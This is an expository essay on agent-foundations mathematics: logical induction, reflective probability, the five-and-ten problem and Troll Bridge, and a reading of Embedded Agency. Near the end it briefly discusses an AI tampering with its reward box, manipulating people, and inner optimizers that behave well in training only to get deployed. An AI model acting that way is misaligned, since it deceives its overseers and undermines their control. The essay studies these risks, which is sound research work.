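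The proof that one exists starts with any assignment p that obeys the first two requirements. The permitted corrections of p are the assignments that also obey them and give probability 1 to a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b whenever a < p(φ) < b. At least one always exists, because we can interpret the symbol P as p, then give probability 1 to every sentence that is true under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. An average of two permitted corrections of p is also permitted. The graph of the map from assignments to their permitted corrections is closed, because a strict inequality that holds for the limit of a sequence of assignments also holds for all assignments close enough to that limit. Fan's theorem then gives an assignment that is one of its own permitted corrections.

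The proof doesn't construct such an assignment or single one out. No such assignment is computable, for the same reason that the limit of a logical inductor's prices isn't. A backtracking search like the one for reflective oracles would find a limit-computable assignment, because any violation of the conditions shows up in a finite part of the assignment. Logical inductors also rely on fixed points, but they use Brouwer's theorem to set each day's prices, which they can compute.

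Let Q be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜Q⌝) < ½. If p(Q) were below ½, p would assign probability 1 to P(⌜Q⌝) < ½, and so p(Q) would be 1. If p(Q) were above ½, p would assign probability 1 to P(⌜Q⌝) > ½, and so p(Q) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so p(Q) is exactly ½. The strict inequalities in the reflection condition are essential. With ≤ instead, p would assign probability 1 to P(⌜Q⌝) ≥ ½, which would make p(Q) equal to 0, again a contradiction.

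The assignment therefore gives probability ½ to the claim that P(⌜Q⌝) is below ½, and probability 1 to the claims that it is within a millionth of ½, within a billionth, and so on. No ordinary number is below ½ and also within every such margin of it, so the assignment must give nonzero probability to interpretations of arithmetic with infinitely small quantities.

The assignment also cannot give probability 1 to its own reflection condition. Let R be the sentence P(⌜Q⌝) < ½, which also has probability ½. One instance of the condition is "if R, then P(⌜R⌝) = 1". If the assignment gave that instance probability 1, it would have to give the sentence "P(⌜R⌝) = 1" probability at least ½. This is impossible, because it already gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(⌜R⌝) lies between 0.4 and 0.6".

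## Following the construction of a logical inductor

No program can compute the probabilities that the 2013 logic gives to arithmetical sentences. A reasoner with limited time needs probabilities that it can compute now and improve as it keeps thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that computes such probabilities for every sentence of a theory like PA.

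### Uncertainty about logic

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that logic already determines, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A short program would find the answer, but someone without a computer might reasonably put the chance at 10 per cent. Unlike uncertainty about a coin toss, which is settled by observing the world, this uncertainty can be settled only by calculation. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, suggests that "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name.

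Standard probability theory doesn't allow the answer of 10 per cent. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and the two claims must be equally probable. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability that it is must be 0. I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. We could apply the law only after someone has proved the implication, but that wouldn't tell us what to believe until then.

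The usual defence of the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who breaks them. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is impossible to meet, because a bookmaker can profit by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookmaker argument but limit the bookmakers' computing time.

Levine connects this to programs that read each other's source code. FairBot_k either finds a proof that its opponent cooperates or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could estimate the probability of cooperation before any proof is found.

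### Shares, traders and exploitation

A deductive process is a program that adds finitely many sentences to a list each day. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A market gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the prices as offers by the reasoner, who must buy or sell shares at those prices.

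PA neither proves nor disproves some sentences, so we need a way to value shares that may never pay out. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives and assigns true to every sentence the deductive process has published by then. A world that makes "1 + 1 = 3" true can be plausible until the deductive process rules it out.

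A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, in time polynomial in the day number. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader exploits the market if the value of its cash and shares, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. On day 9 the trader is down $4.50 in the worst plausible world. On day 10 it is up $5 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

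A trader can exploit a market even if its shares never pay out. If "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and "PA is inconsistent" costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the twenty shares are worth $10 in total, even though PA proves neither sentence.

The logical induction criterion says that no trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

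### Setting the prices

Suppose that two traders deal in one sentence, and that at price p they demand 3(0.8 − p) and 1(0.4 − p) shares, where a negative number means a sale. The first acts as if the sentence were 80 per cent likely and the second as if it were 40 per cent likely, and the first trades three times as heavily. Their net demand is

3(0.8 − p) + 1(0.4 − p) = 2.8 − 4p,

which is 0 at p = 0.7. At this price the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. If the sentence is true, the first gains 9 cents and the second loses 9. If it is false, the first loses 21 cents and the second gains 21. Together they take no money from the market in either case.

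For one sentence, the one-dimensional argument for Brouwer's theorem shows that a suitable price exists. Net demand is continuous, so if it isn't 0 anywhere, it is positive at every price or negative at every price. If it is always positive, the algorithm can set the price to $1, and nobody profits by paying $1 for a share. If it is always negative, the algorithm can set the price to $0, and nobody profits by selling for nothing.

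With more sentences, the demand for one can depend on the price of another. For example, suppose there is a second sentence with price q, and a third trader that treats the two sentences as equivalent. This trader buys q − p shares of the first and p − q shares of the second, so it buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. Net demand for the second sentence is 0 only when q = p, and the first two traders then set both prices at 0.7. The third trader has no estimate of its own, but its trades apply the first two traders' estimate to the second sentence.

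We can solve this example with two linear equations, but real strategies can multiply prices and take maximums, and many sentences may affect one another, so the construction needs Brouwer's theorem. The possible prices of m sentences form an m-dimensional cube. We map each point of the cube to another by adding the net demand for each sentence to its price, then replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. The map is continuous because the strategies are, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, each sentence has no net demand, or has net buyers at a price of 1, or has net sellers at a price of 0. The traders as a group therefore can't profit in any world.

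Applying the map repeatedly may not find the fixed point. In the example with two traders, the price goes from 0.5 to 1, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The algorithm instead searches through lists of rational prices until it finds a list at which the traders' combined gain on day n is at most 2^−n dollars in every world. The search must end because all prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition. The combined gain over all days is then less than $1.

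### Limiting losses and combining the traders

A limit on the combined gain doesn't protect the market from each trader, because one could make unlimited profits while another made equal losses. The algorithm therefore gives traders budgets. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10, is down $6 in some plausible world, and proposes a trade that would lose another $8 there. Only $4 of the budget remains in that world, so the algorithm halves the whole trade. It also blocks all the trader's later trades, because the original trade would have exceeded the budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget never affects it.

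The last step combines all the traders into one. The algorithm lists every trader by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping the program when it reaches the time limit set by the polynomial. It uses this method because no program can list exactly the programs that run in polynomial time. Trader number k joins on day k, in separate copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm multiplies the trades of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds the results. All copies of a trader with budgets larger than the most it could have lost so far make the same trades, so the algorithm can handle them as a single term.

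The weights reduce the influence of traders that lose money. Once a trader is down $10 in some plausible world, its copies with budgets up to $10 stop trading, and the remaining copies together have about a thousandth of the trader's original weight.

Each day the algorithm works out this combined strategy and then finds prices for it. To see that no trader exploits the result, add up the most that all the copies can lose, which is

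the sum, over all k and b, of b × 2^(−k−b) = $2.

The combined trader gets a fixed fraction of each copy's profits and loses at most $2 elsewhere, so if one copy made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too. But the pricing step keeps the combined trader's gain below $1, so no copy can make unlimited profits.

### The main theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their theorems from the criterion, so the results hold for every logical inductor. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market for which the theorem was false.

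Convergence means that the price of each sentence approaches a limit. Suppose instead that some price keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time. Because it never holds more than one share, its risk stays small while its profits grow without bound. This strategy is discontinuous at 40 cents, so the real proof has the trader buy gradually as the price falls from 45 to 40 and sell gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. The cap of one share is essential, because a trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 could make a profit every time and still have no bound on its possible losses.

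Logical induction takes its name from a theorem about patterns. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general and can prove it for each input only by tracing the program's run, which takes longer and longer. Let φₙ say that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. The price of φₙ on day n approaches $1, even if the deductive process takes vastly longer than n days to publish φₙ. Otherwise a trader could buy φₙ whenever it cost less than 95 cents on day n, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents, and start again. To stay within its time limit, the trader spends only n steps on day n looking for the proof. The result covers any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas after verifying enough of them.

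Some sequences of sentences have only a statistical pattern, such as claims that particular distant digits of π are 7s. If no trader can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for distant digits. An inductor also learns relationships between sentences. For the program above, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to about $1 long before anyone knows which is true.

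Calibration is more complicated. Among the sentences in a sequence that an inductor prices at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true converges to about 80 per cent if it converges at all. It might not converge if, for example, one distant digit of π determines whether a single sentence is true, another determines this for the next 10 sentences, another for the next 100, and so on. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence, but after a billion true sentences in a row those prices look badly calibrated. In such cases, the proportion is still guaranteed to keep returning to the right value. It does converge if the inductor's predictions are far enough apart for a trader to find out each result before the next prediction.

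In a logical inductor for PA, the price of a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes converges to a limit strictly between $0 and $1. If the limit were $0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 on an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. The limiting price of "PA is consistent" is therefore below $1. But for any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows.

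Finally, an inductor comes to trust its own later prices. Its price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects on any later day, since otherwise a trader could profit from the expected change. Even if it now gives φ a low probability, it comes to give φ a probability of about 95 per cent or more conditional on its later price for φ being above 95 cents. PA has no such general trust in its own proofs, since by Löb's theorem it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction.

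### A sentence about its own price

The diagonal lemma supplies, for each day n, a sentence χₙ equivalent to

the price of χₙ on day n is below ½.

If the price is 40 cents, χₙ is true and buyers make 60 cents a share, while if the price is 60 cents, χₙ is false and sellers make 60 cents a share. A trader could exploit any market whose prices for these sentences kept differing from ½ by at least some fixed amount, so the price of χₙ on day n approaches ½.

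The actual price is a rational number. If it is 0.49998, for example, then χₙ is true. PA can prove this by running the algorithm, and the price of χₙ rises towards $1 on later days. On day n, traders can't profit because their strategies are continuous. A trader that bought a full share at any price below ½ and sold one at any price of ½ or more would leave no price at which demand was 0.

If we replace ½ by 0.8, the price approaches 80 cents. Each sentence is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents. If the proportion of true sentences settles, about 80 per cent of them are true, so the price falls just below the threshold four times as often as it falls on or above it.

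An inductor's trust in its later prices must allow for self-referential sentences. Let χ be a sentence stating that its own price on some later day will be below ½. If the later price is ½ or more, χ is false, so the inductor should give χ a probability near 0 conditional on such a price. The self-trust theorem therefore uses a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price passes the threshold. Conditional on the later price being extremely close to ½, the inductor gives χ a probability of about ½.

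### Where the guarantees stop

The theorems hold only in the long run. One could set every price on day 23 to 0 and still have a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give any trader unlimited profits. Even the specific algorithm may take a very long time to learn. Suppose the trader that bets on φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is twentieth on the list and never risks as much as $1. Its copy with a budget of $1 has weight 2^−21, so the proof guarantees only that its profits stay below 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. If the trader earns 5 cents from each pricing mistake, the algorithm could make nearly 126 million mistakes without exceeding that bound.

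As with other uncomputable limits, no computable function bounds in general how long it takes a price to settle within a given margin of its limit. This holds even for theorems alone. If we could compute a deadline for each theorem's price to come within any given margin of $1 and stay there, we could decide whether a sentence was a theorem by searching for either a proof or a price that was too low after the deadline.

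The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. To check one list of prices for 100 sentences by brute force, it must consider up to 2^100 worlds, or about 10^30, and it may have to check a huge number of lists. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's predictor and don't intend it for practical use. The algorithm also has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

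An agent choosing between actions needs to know what would happen if it took an action that it won't take. If the agent is a fixed program that cooperates, "the program defects" and "the program defects and gets 3 points" are both refutable, so their prices fall towards 0. One could divide the second price by the first to get a conditional probability. But the theorems guarantee only that both prices approach 0, which doesn't determine their ratio. If the prices are 0.0001 and 0.00008, the ratio is 80 per cent, and if the second price drops to 0.00001, it is 10 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues call the question of such impossible suppositions "interesting but unclear".

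### What no computable inductive logic can do

Hilary Putnam asked for an inductive logic whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities people could use, ideally by computing them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these two demands conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

Their strongest result depends on a condition that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. Under this condition, the probability of "every number has property A" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. If probabilities satisfy this condition and the usual laws, and theorems of PA get probability 1, then every sentence that a finite calculation can check gets 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, because PA proves or refutes it. By Gaifman's condition, the same holds for sentences that add one quantifier,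 then two, and so on. The sentences with probability 1 are therefore exactly the truths of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines that set, so the probabilities are not at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

If we drop Gaifman's condition and keep the rest, some assignments are limit computable, but none is computable. Mercier and colleagues build a limit-computable one by going through all sentences in order and adding each to PA unless its negation is already provable. The resulting assignment gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. Mixing several such assignments gives probabilities that can change with evidence.

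These results allow for logical inductors and explain why some of their limitations are unavoidable. An inductor's limiting prices obey the usual laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1, so they can be at best limit computable. They also have to violate Gaifman's condition, as they do for the consistency of PA. For each number, the price of "this number does not code a proof of a contradiction" approaches $1, but the price of the claim that no number codes such a proof stays below $1. The daily prices can be computable because they don't obey the laws perfectly on any day. Each day, the algorithm gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so it gives most theorems a price of 0.

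Mercier and colleagues consider a limit-computable probability no more useful to people than one that arithmetic can't define, because we never know how close the current estimate is to the limit. This objection also applies to an inductor's limiting prices. An inductor is still more useful than a sequence of estimates that only has the right limit, because its daily prices also reflect patterns before the proofs arrive, but nobody can compute how soon they will do so.

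### The logic behind the paper

Unlike some other parts of the paper, the construction needs only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It treats a sentence such as "there is an x with property A" as a single unit, to which a world assigns true or false. The rules for quantifiers enter only as axioms that the deductive process outputs.

| Background | Where the paper uses it |
|---|---|
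| Truth assignments to sentences built with connectives | Plausible worlds and exploitation |
| A program that lists a theory's theorems | The deductive process |
| Polynomial time and continuous functions | Traders |
| Brouwer's theorem | Existence of suitable prices |
| Encoding programs in arithmetic | Expected values, and sentences about programs, consistency and prices |
| The diagonal lemma | Sentences about their own prices |
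| Undecidability of a theory's theorems | The lack of a computable waiting time |
| Kolmogorov complexity and universal semimeasures | Comparisons with Solomonoff's predictor |

A reader can follow the construction and the trader arguments above without Löb's theorem, the derivability conditions or provability logic.

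## Reading Embedded Agency against the theorems behind it

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018) presents many of the problems behind these theorems in words and drawings, with very little mathematics. It first came out as a hand-drawn sequence, and a text version (2019) followed early the next year. Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised both in August 2020. In *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* (2020), Demski says the old version often "gestured at an idea" without really explaining it.

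The essay contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. AIXI works in the same way. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed screen or controller, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she consists of the same stuff as everything around her. Four groups of problems follow:

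- **Decision theory:** how Emmy can compare actions when her choice is just another fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can form beliefs about a world too large to fit in her head.
- **Robust delegation:** how she can build a more capable successor that still pursues her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

Demski and Garrabrant call the essay an informal survey and send readers to the papers for proofs. They wrote it for people who might find these problems puzzling in their own right. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is. They don't expect future AI systems to be written in second-order logic, or to fail because they are bad at counterfactuals.

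### A procedure for checking its claims

1. Find the theorem behind the claim, starting with the papers the essay cites for that topic.
2. Write down what the theorem assumes about the agent, its theory and its computing time.
3. If the essay's agent meets those assumptions, the claim is a result. If the theorem concerns something that only resembles the agent, the claim is an analogy. If there is no theorem, it is an open problem.

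| Part | Claim | Theorem | What the theorem needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | "the agent will always choose 5" | Löb's theorem | An agent that compares actions by searching for proofs, and a long enough search | Result for that agent |
| World-models | "the posterior can oscillate forever" | A fact about random walks | An agent with no true hypothesis | Result |
| World-models | A map can create a "liar-paradox-like situation" | The diagonal lemma | A theory that can describe its own sentences | Analogy |
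| World-models | "no computable distribution" fits a rich theory | The first incompleteness theorem | A consistent theory with effective axioms and enough arithmetic, whose theorems all get probability 1 | Result |
| Delegation | Agents that "trust the output of their own reasoning" are inconsistent | Löb's theorem | An agent that believes exactly what one theory proves | Result for that agent, open for most others |
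| Delegation | A quantilizer's average overestimate is "at most" c/f | An inequality about averages | A trusted range of actions with a known average error | Result |
| Subsystems | Testing a program takes "uncomputably long" | The Busy Beaver function outgrows every computable function | A tester who sees only outputs and wants certainty | Result for the worst case |
| Subsystems | Misaligned inner optimizers are "a real possibility" | None | | Open problem |

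The claim about oscillation comes without an example, but a coin can illustrate it. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The odds therefore follow a random walk, and the agent becomes almost certain of each hypothesis in turn, infinitely often. Its predictions are still respectable, since with equal starting weights its total log loss never exceeds either hypothesis's by more than one bit. Problems arise when the agent uses its beliefs for anything other than prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment has some weight in the prior, an assumption called realizability. In an AXRP interview (2021), the researcher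 Vanessa Kosoy argues that anyone who wants to prove an AI aligned will have to deal with cases where realizability fails.

In the liar example, a road crew sees a map of the unfinished road and then builds the road to prove the map wrong. The map fails because of how the crew behaves, without any use of the diagonal lemma. If the map could give a probability that the road turns left, and the crew's probability of turning left varied continuously with the map's, Brouwer's theorem would guarantee that an accurate map exists.

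A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, picks at random from the best-looking fraction of a trusted range of actions. Suppose its estimates are wrong by $1 on average over the whole range, and it picks from the top 1 per cent. In the worst case all the error lies in that 1 per cent, so the estimates there are wrong by at most $100 on average. This bound holds only if "error" means the size of the mistake, whatever its direction. If overestimates could cancel underestimates, the average error could be zero while the top 1 per cent was wrong by any amount.

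The 2020 revision added the Busy Beaver argument. A tester watches a program print 1s and wants to know whether it will ever print a 0. To be certain about every program of length L, the tester must wait for the slowest one that eventually prints a 0, and no computable function of L bounds that wait. Demski and Garrabrant add that the average wait is also uncomputably long, even if all the other programs are easy cases. That is true, but in that case a single program accounts for the long average, and a short test would give the right verdict on the rest. The argument is worrying if something selects for the rare program, as an optimizer that behaved well only during testing might. They also say the problem would be easy if we could examine the code. This is right for finding *one* program that never prints a 0, but by Rice's theorem no method of inspection works for every program.

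### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Let A be the agent's choice and U the payoff, which a second program computes by returning 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. Each program has access to the other's source code. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. We would expect it to find no such proof.

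Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, so that P states that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing. If the search has no length limit, PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → A = 5 | The agent's code |
| 2 | A = 5 → U = 5 | The payoff program's code |
| 3 | A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0) | If A is 5, then "A = 10" is false, and a false sentence implies anything |
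| 4 | A = 5 → P | From 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □P → P | From 1 and 4 |
| 6 | P | Löb's theorem, from 5 |

The agent finds the proof of P and takes $5. P is then true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. The statement "if the agent takes $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call proofs like the agent's spurious.

*Embedded Agency* conveys most of this in prose. It explains that a proof of P would make the agent take $5, that taking $5 would make P true, and that the argument is valid although it sounds circular. It also acknowledges that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes $5 if it finds a suitable proof and takes $10 only by default.

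The derivation also shows what kind of sentence the agent's choice is. Let a be "the agent takes $5". P is equivalent to a, since its first half is always true and its second half is true only if the agent doesn't take $10. PA refutes the other two sentences in which x is greater than y, so they make no difference, and the agent's rule reduces to

a ↔ □a.

This is Henkin's sentence and also the equation for FairBot playing against itself. The reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate costs this agent $5.

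Only line 1 depends on how the agent turns proofs into actions, and readers of the prose can miss this. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader questioned the use of Löb's theorem. A reply pointed out that proving A = 5 is different from taking $5, since an agent's code could make it take $10 when it finds that proof.

If the search stops after a fixed time, the argument needs Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem instead of the version printed in the essay. As with FairBot_k, the agent then takes the $5 if its time limit is above some threshold. This is what the essay means by the condition that the agent searches for long enough.

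A more natural agent would look for a proof about each action and take the action with the higher proven payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that, for this agent, the spurious argument requires the agent to know which proof about the $10 it would find first. If the argument didn't require this, the agent could also use it to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

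Searching for short proofs first helps in the simple case, because the honest proofs are very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) had already shown a weakness. If the payoff program runs a long computation before paying out the $10, the honest proof has to include the steps of that computation. The spurious proof doesn't, so it stays about the same length and the search may find it first.

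The problem also depends on comparing actions. Fallenstein observes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent is safe if it only has to prove that its chosen action reaches a fixed goal, because it does take that action and so the conditional it proves has a true antecedent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents work this way. An agent is vulnerable again if it keeps a fallback action and switches when it proves that another is better, because it may falsely conclude that the fallback would have been worse.

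### Acting against proofs of one's own choice

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent won't take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) explains why this works. Suppose PA proved that taking $10 yields nothing. PA also proves, from the payoff program's code, that taking $10 yields $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The agent would then take $10, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes $10.

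Like FairBot, the agent needs an oracle for this. Benson-Tilsen objects that the rule undermines the agent's knowledge of itself, and doubts that an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. But Benson-Tilsen also proves that something like it is unavoidable for agents that know their search order. For every action, such an agent must look first for a proof of the highest possible payoff, because any other order leads to a bad choice in some universe. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible.

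The rule has a worse cost, which Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, a post on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, for a score of −10, if the agent crosses only because of the chicken rule. In this version the agent assigns probabilities to its actions, gives every theorem probability 1, and crosses at once if it gives crossing probability 0. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

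1. Suppose PA proves Q and the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain that crossing scores −10, so it can't have crossed for the expected payoff.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. Therefore, if PA proves Q, then Q is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

The agent doesn't cross, and wouldn't even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. It never weighs the small chance that its logic is inconsistent against the 10 points for crossing safely. One commenter thought this reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses without good reason has shown that something is wrong with it. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because avoiding it makes the move look insane. Demski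 calls the agent's situation a catch-22, because agents fall for spurious proofs without the chicken rule and refuse to cross with it.

Probabilities don't remove the original problem either. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking $10 would turn out badly. The bets are void unless the agent takes the $10, which it never does, so the trader never loses. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random fixes this case, but a random act can have different consequences from a settled policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard. A single unpredictable theft might pay, but an interviewer who could see that the applicant steals as a policy wouldn't hire them.

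The agent lacks an account of what would happen if it did something it provably won't do. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, examines one approach based on causal-style graphs and another based on proof search. By 2021 Demski considered the problem "mostly settled", according to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, but the formal results were still to be written up. The essay's question about counterfactuals is therefore still open as mathematics, although its claim about this particular agent is a theorem.

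### Reading only the essay, or only the theorems

Someone who has read only the essay can correctly explain why AIXI is a poor model of an agent inside its world, and why a true "if" statement can be useless for making a decision. They will also know that a little uncertainty doesn't fix the problem, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95 per cent. But they are likely to misjudge how widely the results apply. The essay's sentence about agents that trust their own reasoning seems to cover every agent, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic beliefs, as Demski and colleagues later stressed. The essay's prose also doesn't show that agents with a fixed goal escape the five-and-ten problem.

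A reader who knows only the theorems would miss most of the second half of Embedded Agency. In the part on delegation, Löb's theorem matters only to the discussion of trusting a smarter successor. The rest concerns goals. For example, an agent that tries to get high scores from a reward box has a reason to tamper with the box. Demski and Garrabrant, following Daniel Dewey, describe another design, in which the agent uses the current box to score the predicted outcome of each plan. A plan to tamper then scores badly, because the current box gives no credit for tampering. Such an agent may still manipulate the people whose wishes the box is supposed to track.

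The part on subsystems relies even less on logic. Its main concern is that a search for good solutions may turn up a program with aims of its own, which does well in training only so that people will deploy it. The Busy Beaver argument shows that testing can't rule this out with certainty. It doesn't show that such programs are likely to arise, which depends on how people train real systems. According to Demski's research mentor profile, MATS's *Abram Demski*, he rates applicants roughly by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill, and a strong mathematician with no philosophy may struggle to see which theorems are worth proving.

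## Judging whether provability logic is still worth learning

Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate and why an agent that acts on proofs can't approve a successor like itself. Few researchers now expect advanced AI to decide anything by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and most recent work in agent foundations uses other mathematics. Whether provability logic is still worth learning depends on how much of it applies to systems that people train rather than write.

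### How the field moved away from proofs

MIRI's researchers never thought that real AI would reason in formal logic. One of them wrote, in comments published by the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based. They expected such systems to face many questions that they lacked the time to settle by deduction, and there was no good theory of how to handle that uncertainty. *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (Soares, 2015) called reasoning about proofs the best formalism available until such a theory arrived, so provability logic was partly a stand-in.

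Logical induction supplied much of the missing theory in 2016. When MIRI updated the guide in March 2019, it sent newcomers to *Embedded Agency* and to Garrabrant's exercises on fixed-point theorems.

MIRI had already shifted to engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017, according to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). Soares wrote in December 2020 that this engineering push had "largely failed". MIRI kept its agent foundations team through 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it, and in 2023 put policy and communications first. At the end of June 2024 it parted with the team. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By December 2025, MIRI was supporting only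 "a small amount" of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

This history is weak evidence about the logic. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that almost any kind of alignment research would succeed in time, and MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update describes the chance of extinction as extremely high unless governments suspend frontier AI research. Someone who expects more time could agree with the leaders entirely about the mathematics and still want to continue it. One reader of the newsletter asked why an institute campaigning for a pause wouldn't fund the research a pause is supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee who personally considered the team's existence a net good replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to pay for it. Another employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

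The people who carried on took up different problems. Demski works on trust between agents that maximize expected utility. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is about what an agent can provably learn. Its main tool, infra-Bayesianism, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, so that the agent can do well even if none of its exact hypotheses is true. Others extend Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. Altair's research group, Dovetail, lists dynamical systems, causal models and computability theory among its *Mathematical tools*, but not provability logic.

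*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that a decent amount is known about tiling for agents that use proofs, at least over finite chains of successors, but that the probabilistic case is "far less explored".

### Successors that are trained, not written

Cole Wyeth argues in *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety* (November 2025) that the Löbian obstacle no longer matters much for safety. Wyeth is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on AIXI and reflective oracles.

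The obstacle once looked urgent because MIRI hoped to build a "seed" AI, a program whose developers understood why it worked and which would become powerful mainly by improving its own code. A seed has to trust a successor that will run computations the seed can specify but can't predict. All of its uncertainty about the successor is logical, since the results follow from code it already has.

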